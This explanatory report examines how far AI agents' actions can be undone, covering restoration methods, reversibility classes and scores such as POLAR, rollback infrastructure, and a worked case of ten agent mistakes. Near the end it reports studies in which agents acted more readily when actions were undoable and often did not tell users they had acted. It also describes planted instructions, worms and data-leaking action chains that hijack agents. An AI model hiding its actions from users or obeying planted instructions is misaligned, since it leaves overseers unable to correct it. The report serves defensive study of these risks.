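| Method | No later edit | Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague edits the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole old file | Works | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
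| Restore only if nobody has edited since | Works | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |
| Merge the old and current versions | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file for a person |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file that they tried.

Git is a system that programmers use to keep successive versions of their code. The registry lists saving a version, called a commit, as restorable because a standard command goes back by one commit. But if a colleague has made a commit since the agent's, that command removes the colleague's commit from the current history and leaves the agent's in place, though the colleague's file stays on disk. When the agent had committed halfway through a merge, the command also did not restore the markers showing that a merge was in progress.

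In a database test, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the new row. An automatic comparison with a copy of the earlier state would have shown a perfect recovery.

A more careful method saved the old value before the agent changed it, and wrote it back only if the agent's value was still there. This method preserved a colleague's later change to a different row. If the colleague had changed the same row, it did nothing and left the decision to a person.

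These were small tests with edits made one at a time, so they can't show how often such losses happen at work. They do show that a restoration succeeds only if it removes the mistake and keeps everyone else's later work.

### Scores instead of classes

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each change a score from 0 to 1 before the agent makes it. A domain expert first writes down how to undo each tool's effects. POLAR then searches these entries for a series of steps that would reverse the proposed change. It blocks the change if it finds none, or if the score is below 0.80.

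A change that another tool exactly reverses can score 1. A change that uses up something irreplaceable, or that reaches outsiders, as an email does, scores 0. A change that someone can only compensate for scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *w* is the author's confidence in the entry and *l* is how much the reversal would lose.

Suppose an airline's AI agent moves a passenger to a later flight, and moving her back would require paying a fare difference. If *w* is 0.95 and *l* is 0.10, the score is 0.855 and POLAR allows the change. If *l* is 0.20, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks it. When undoing a change takes several steps, POLAR uses the lowest score.

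In tests with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, POLAR improved average task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. With POLAR, four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most scores on the shop tasks fell, probably because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

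Even the gains on the airline tasks may have little to do with POLAR's scoring. One test let POLAR count only exact reversals. The airline's tools have none, so POLAR refused almost every change, but one model still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from making changes. The task scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

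Zhai and colleagues classify actions to handle users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their four classes are actions that only read, actions that can be exactly reversed, actions that can only be compensated for, and actions that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. When the user gives a new instruction, the agent goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with it. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps.

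Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible. They differ because Zhai and colleagues ask whether the user can still get an acceptable result, and Waghmare and Sufi ask whether anyone can take the effect back. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but it would achieve very little if the email contained another customer's medical record.

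### Shares of tools and shares of actions

More than a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are irreversible, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. The paper's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

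Both figures could be right, because agents use some tools far more than others. Suppose an agent has five tools, and only the one that sends emails does something irreversible. That is a fifth of its tools, but if the agent reads or edits files 992 times and sends eight emails, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible.

Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference. They calculate the share of an agent's tools that only read or have an exact reversal, which is 80% for the agent with five tools. They conclude that at least 20% of its actions will have unavoidable costs if the user's instructions change. That would be at least 200 actions in 1,000, but the agent in the example has sent only eight emails. The conclusion would hold only if the agent used every tool equally often and every email conflicted with the new instructions.

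Tools that can change something, such as a file or a bank balance, can also make up a larger share of use than of the tools available. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found that they were 36% of the 177,436 MCP tools it studied but accounted for about 65% of downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one person may install a tool and never run it, while another runs it a thousand times a day.

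Anthropic's estimate has weaknesses too. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't reliably tell real work from tests or follow a whole job from start to finish. Jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, count for more in the sample, which probably lowers the estimated share of irreversible calls. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up almost half of the calls, and Anthropic expected riskier uses to grow.

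Neither share measures harm. Most emails to customers can't be undone and do no damage, while one wire transfer could ruin a small firm. PocketOS eventually recovered its deleted database, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, treats an action's stakes and its reversibility as separate reasons to watch an agent closely.

Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a company's agents would take about 2,900 irreversible actions a year if they took 1,000 actions a day.

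### Rollbacks as infrastructure

Whether anyone can undo an action depends partly on what other companies have built. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes building more ways to undo what agents do. This "rollback infrastructure" includes both the mechanism that reverses an action and a standard way to request the reversal. Banks already cancel some fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. The paper proposes making such services easier to use, expanding them to handle many more requests, and creating them in fields that have none.

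They describe three uses for undoing agents' actions. A user could reverse what a faulty or hijacked agent had done. The operator of a messaging system could withdraw messages carrying a "worm", which takes over the agents that read it and makes them pass it on. Two companies could let their agents trade on the condition that an independent monitor would reverse the deal if one agent had tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards.

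They also include the leaking of sensitive information among the actions that a rollback might undo, which claims too much.

Whoever has to reverse the action may also object. A shop can't plan its stock if customers' agents keep cancelling orders, and checking each cancellation request takes staff or computing time. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits are large enough, as Congress did when it gave cardholders the right to dispute charges.

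Rollbacks, like cancelled trades and bank refunds, could make people careless. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this with insurance that has premiums or a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. With a $500 deductible, a firm whose agent made 100 mistaken purchases of $400 each would bear the whole $40,000, so it would have good reason to supervise the agent. The insurance would still cover most of a single $50,000 mistake.

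*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined and finds that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still. An agent's software has to prepare for a reversal when it acts, for example by saving the reference number that a later refund would need, but few systems do this yet.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that labels each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. It offers only the recovery steps that the application supports, and if a colleague has changed something in the meantime, it shows the conflict instead of overwriting the change. In a study with 37 people, users felt more in control and trusted the agent more than with a chat interface, although the researchers had made the agent's results identical in both. Because people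 may trust an agent more whether or not the agent deserves it, the labels need to be right.

Companies can also hold an agent's actions until a person approves them. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen suggests saving the agent's emails as drafts and queuing its chat messages, so that a person can approve them in batches. The post estimates that checking 20 routine actions would take two to five minutes. Like Gray's postponed cash payment, this delays the action itself. However, an agent that treats an unsent email as sent may write to the same customer again and refer to a message still awaiting approval.

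### Ten actions, 26 hours later

Users approve fewer actions in advance as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, but a user who isn't watching can't do that and will learn of a mistake only from the log.

Suppose a small American manufacturer uses an AI agent for office work. At about 5 p.m. on Monday, the agent makes ten mistakes within a few minutes. The manager reads the log at 7 p.m. on Tuesday, 26 hours later. The classes below are an interpretation of Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, not ratings from their registry.

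| What the agent did | Class | What is still possible | Who can do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a clause in a shared contract file | R1 | Restore the clause and keep later edits | Anyone who can edit the file | When the old version expires |
| Deleted Tuesday's 10 a.m. meeting from the calendar | R1 | Restore the entry, but not the missed meeting | The calendar's owner | 30 days after deletion |
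| Deleted a storage volume | R3 | Restore all the data | The firm's administrator | 5 p.m. on Wednesday |
| Bought a $900 printer with the company card | R2 | Return it for a refund, less postage | The firm, if the shop agrees | The shop's return date |
| Wired $18,000 to a fraudster | R3 | Recover whatever is left | The recipient's bank | None fixed, but every hour counts |
| Sold 200 shares after hours at $54 | R3 | Buy them back at today's price | The firm | Cancellation closed at 5:30 p.m. on Monday |
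| Sent $2,000 of ether to the wrong address | R4 | Ask for it back | The recipient | None |
| Emailed one customer's prices to another | R4 | Ask for the email to be deleted | The recipient | "Undo send" closed after 30 seconds |
| Posted a database key on a public forum | R4 | Cancel the key, but not any copying | The firm's administrator | At once |
| Told a machine to drill 40 metal plates in the wrong place | R3 or R4 | Replace the plates | The firm | Before each plate was drilled |

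The manager should deal with the posted key first instead of working through the log in order, because someone may already be using it. The manager can cancel the key in minutes, even though posting it can't be undone.

Next, the firm should report the wire to its bank and the FBI, although the thief has had more than a day to move the money. The storage volume is less urgent because the firm's host delays deletions by 48 hours, as Railway now does, and the administrator has 22 hours left. The contract can wait until morning.

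The shares had last sold at $60, so $54 was low enough that the exchange could have cancelled the sale if the firm's broker had asked in time. The price is now $61, so buying the 200 shares back costs $12,200. The sale brought in $10,800, which leaves the firm with a loss of $1,400.

As with the $95 shoes that Dana's agent bought, the firm has no obvious ground for a chargeback on the printer and depends on the shop's returns policy.

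The drilled plates don't fit neatly into one class. Waghmare and Sufi class physical changes as "hard to recover" and unrecoverable destruction as irreversible, and drilling is a physical change that can't be undone. The classification hardly matters to the firm, because new plates cost $30 each, or $1,200 for all 40.

If the manager had read the log at 5:20 p.m. on Monday, five of the ten actions would have turned out better. The exchange could still have cancelled the share sale. The manager could have restored the meeting before anyone missed it, and strangers would have had the key for only 20 minutes. The bank would have had a better chance of freezing the $18,000. If the machine drills one plate a minute, the manager would have saved 20 plates. It was already too late to get back the ether or the email.

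The firm will probably pay for most of this itself. If the wire transfer can't be recalled and the recipient of the ether doesn't answer, the firm will have lost $22,600, plus the postage on the printer. It could recover some of that if its insurance or its contract with the agent's supplier covers such mistakes.

### Does the class belong to the tool?

Critics could say that these classes describe the setting more than the tool. The agent's deletion of the storage volume might have been permanent immediately with a different host. This host makes it permanent at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, although the tool and the log entry stay the same.

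Waghmare and Sufi's own experiments support the objection. They typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost text in a "rich" editor, which allows formatting. The registry has one class for closing a tab, regardless of the browser or what the user was writing.

They accept that a tool's name is not enough to classify it, so their system lets a company change a tool's class if it records a reason, though the company can never lower the class of a disclosure. An edit can count as restorable if the company's software confirms that it saved a copy first. In recordings of agents working on test tasks, only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions to count as restorable. The classifier also relies on the company's confirmation, because it doesn't make the copy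 or check that it is complete.

The objection holds for the middle of the scale, where Sufi disagreed with most of the ratings. It is less convincing at the ends, because a firm can't take back prices that a customer has read, whatever the host or browser. A company could therefore use the published class as a first guess, test its own recovery methods before letting an agent act alone, and set an expiry time on every promise to undo an action.

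### When reversible actions add up

A harder objection is that a series of harmless or reversible actions can do something irreversible. For example, an agent can read a customer list and then visit a web page, putting the customers' names in the page's address. Each step seems harmless by itself, but whoever runs the website then has the list. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary access controls miss such cases because they judge each request separately.

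Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the company has approved the destination. They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of those runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused all 29 actions for approval, while a simpler rule that requires approval before every change would have paused 18.

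Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the extra protection raised the number of approval requests only slightly, from 1,895 to 1,904. But all 11 of the additional cases depended on treating web visits as a possible leak, and a replay can't test whether a busy person would have refused the request.

Small costs can build up in the same way. The default rule for compensable actions lets an agent act within an approved budget. If the budget is $50 per action, an agent could give away 2,000 vouchers worth $40 each, or $80,000 in total, without asking anyone. A limit on the total would prevent this. POLAR has a similar gap because it gives a series of steps the lowest score of any step in it. Ten steps that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together, whereas multiplying the scores would give about 0.21. POLAR adds up losses only to choose between recovery plans that have already passed.

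Calling an action reversible may also make agents less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on tasks in which they might act on incomplete information. In one version, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when someone could undo the action. Users can't undo an action they don't know about, and in another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

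Many agents can also make the same mistake at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), which argues for counting risk across a fleet of agents, examined test runs in which different agents encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents produced the same outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion.

Suppose such an instruction leads 100 firms' agents to delete their storage volumes on the same night. The host keeps deleted data for 48 hours, and its only available engineer needs half an hour to recover each firm's data. Any one of the deletions can be reversed, but reversing all 100 would take 50 hours. Even if the engineer started at once and worked without a break, four firms' data would be lost.
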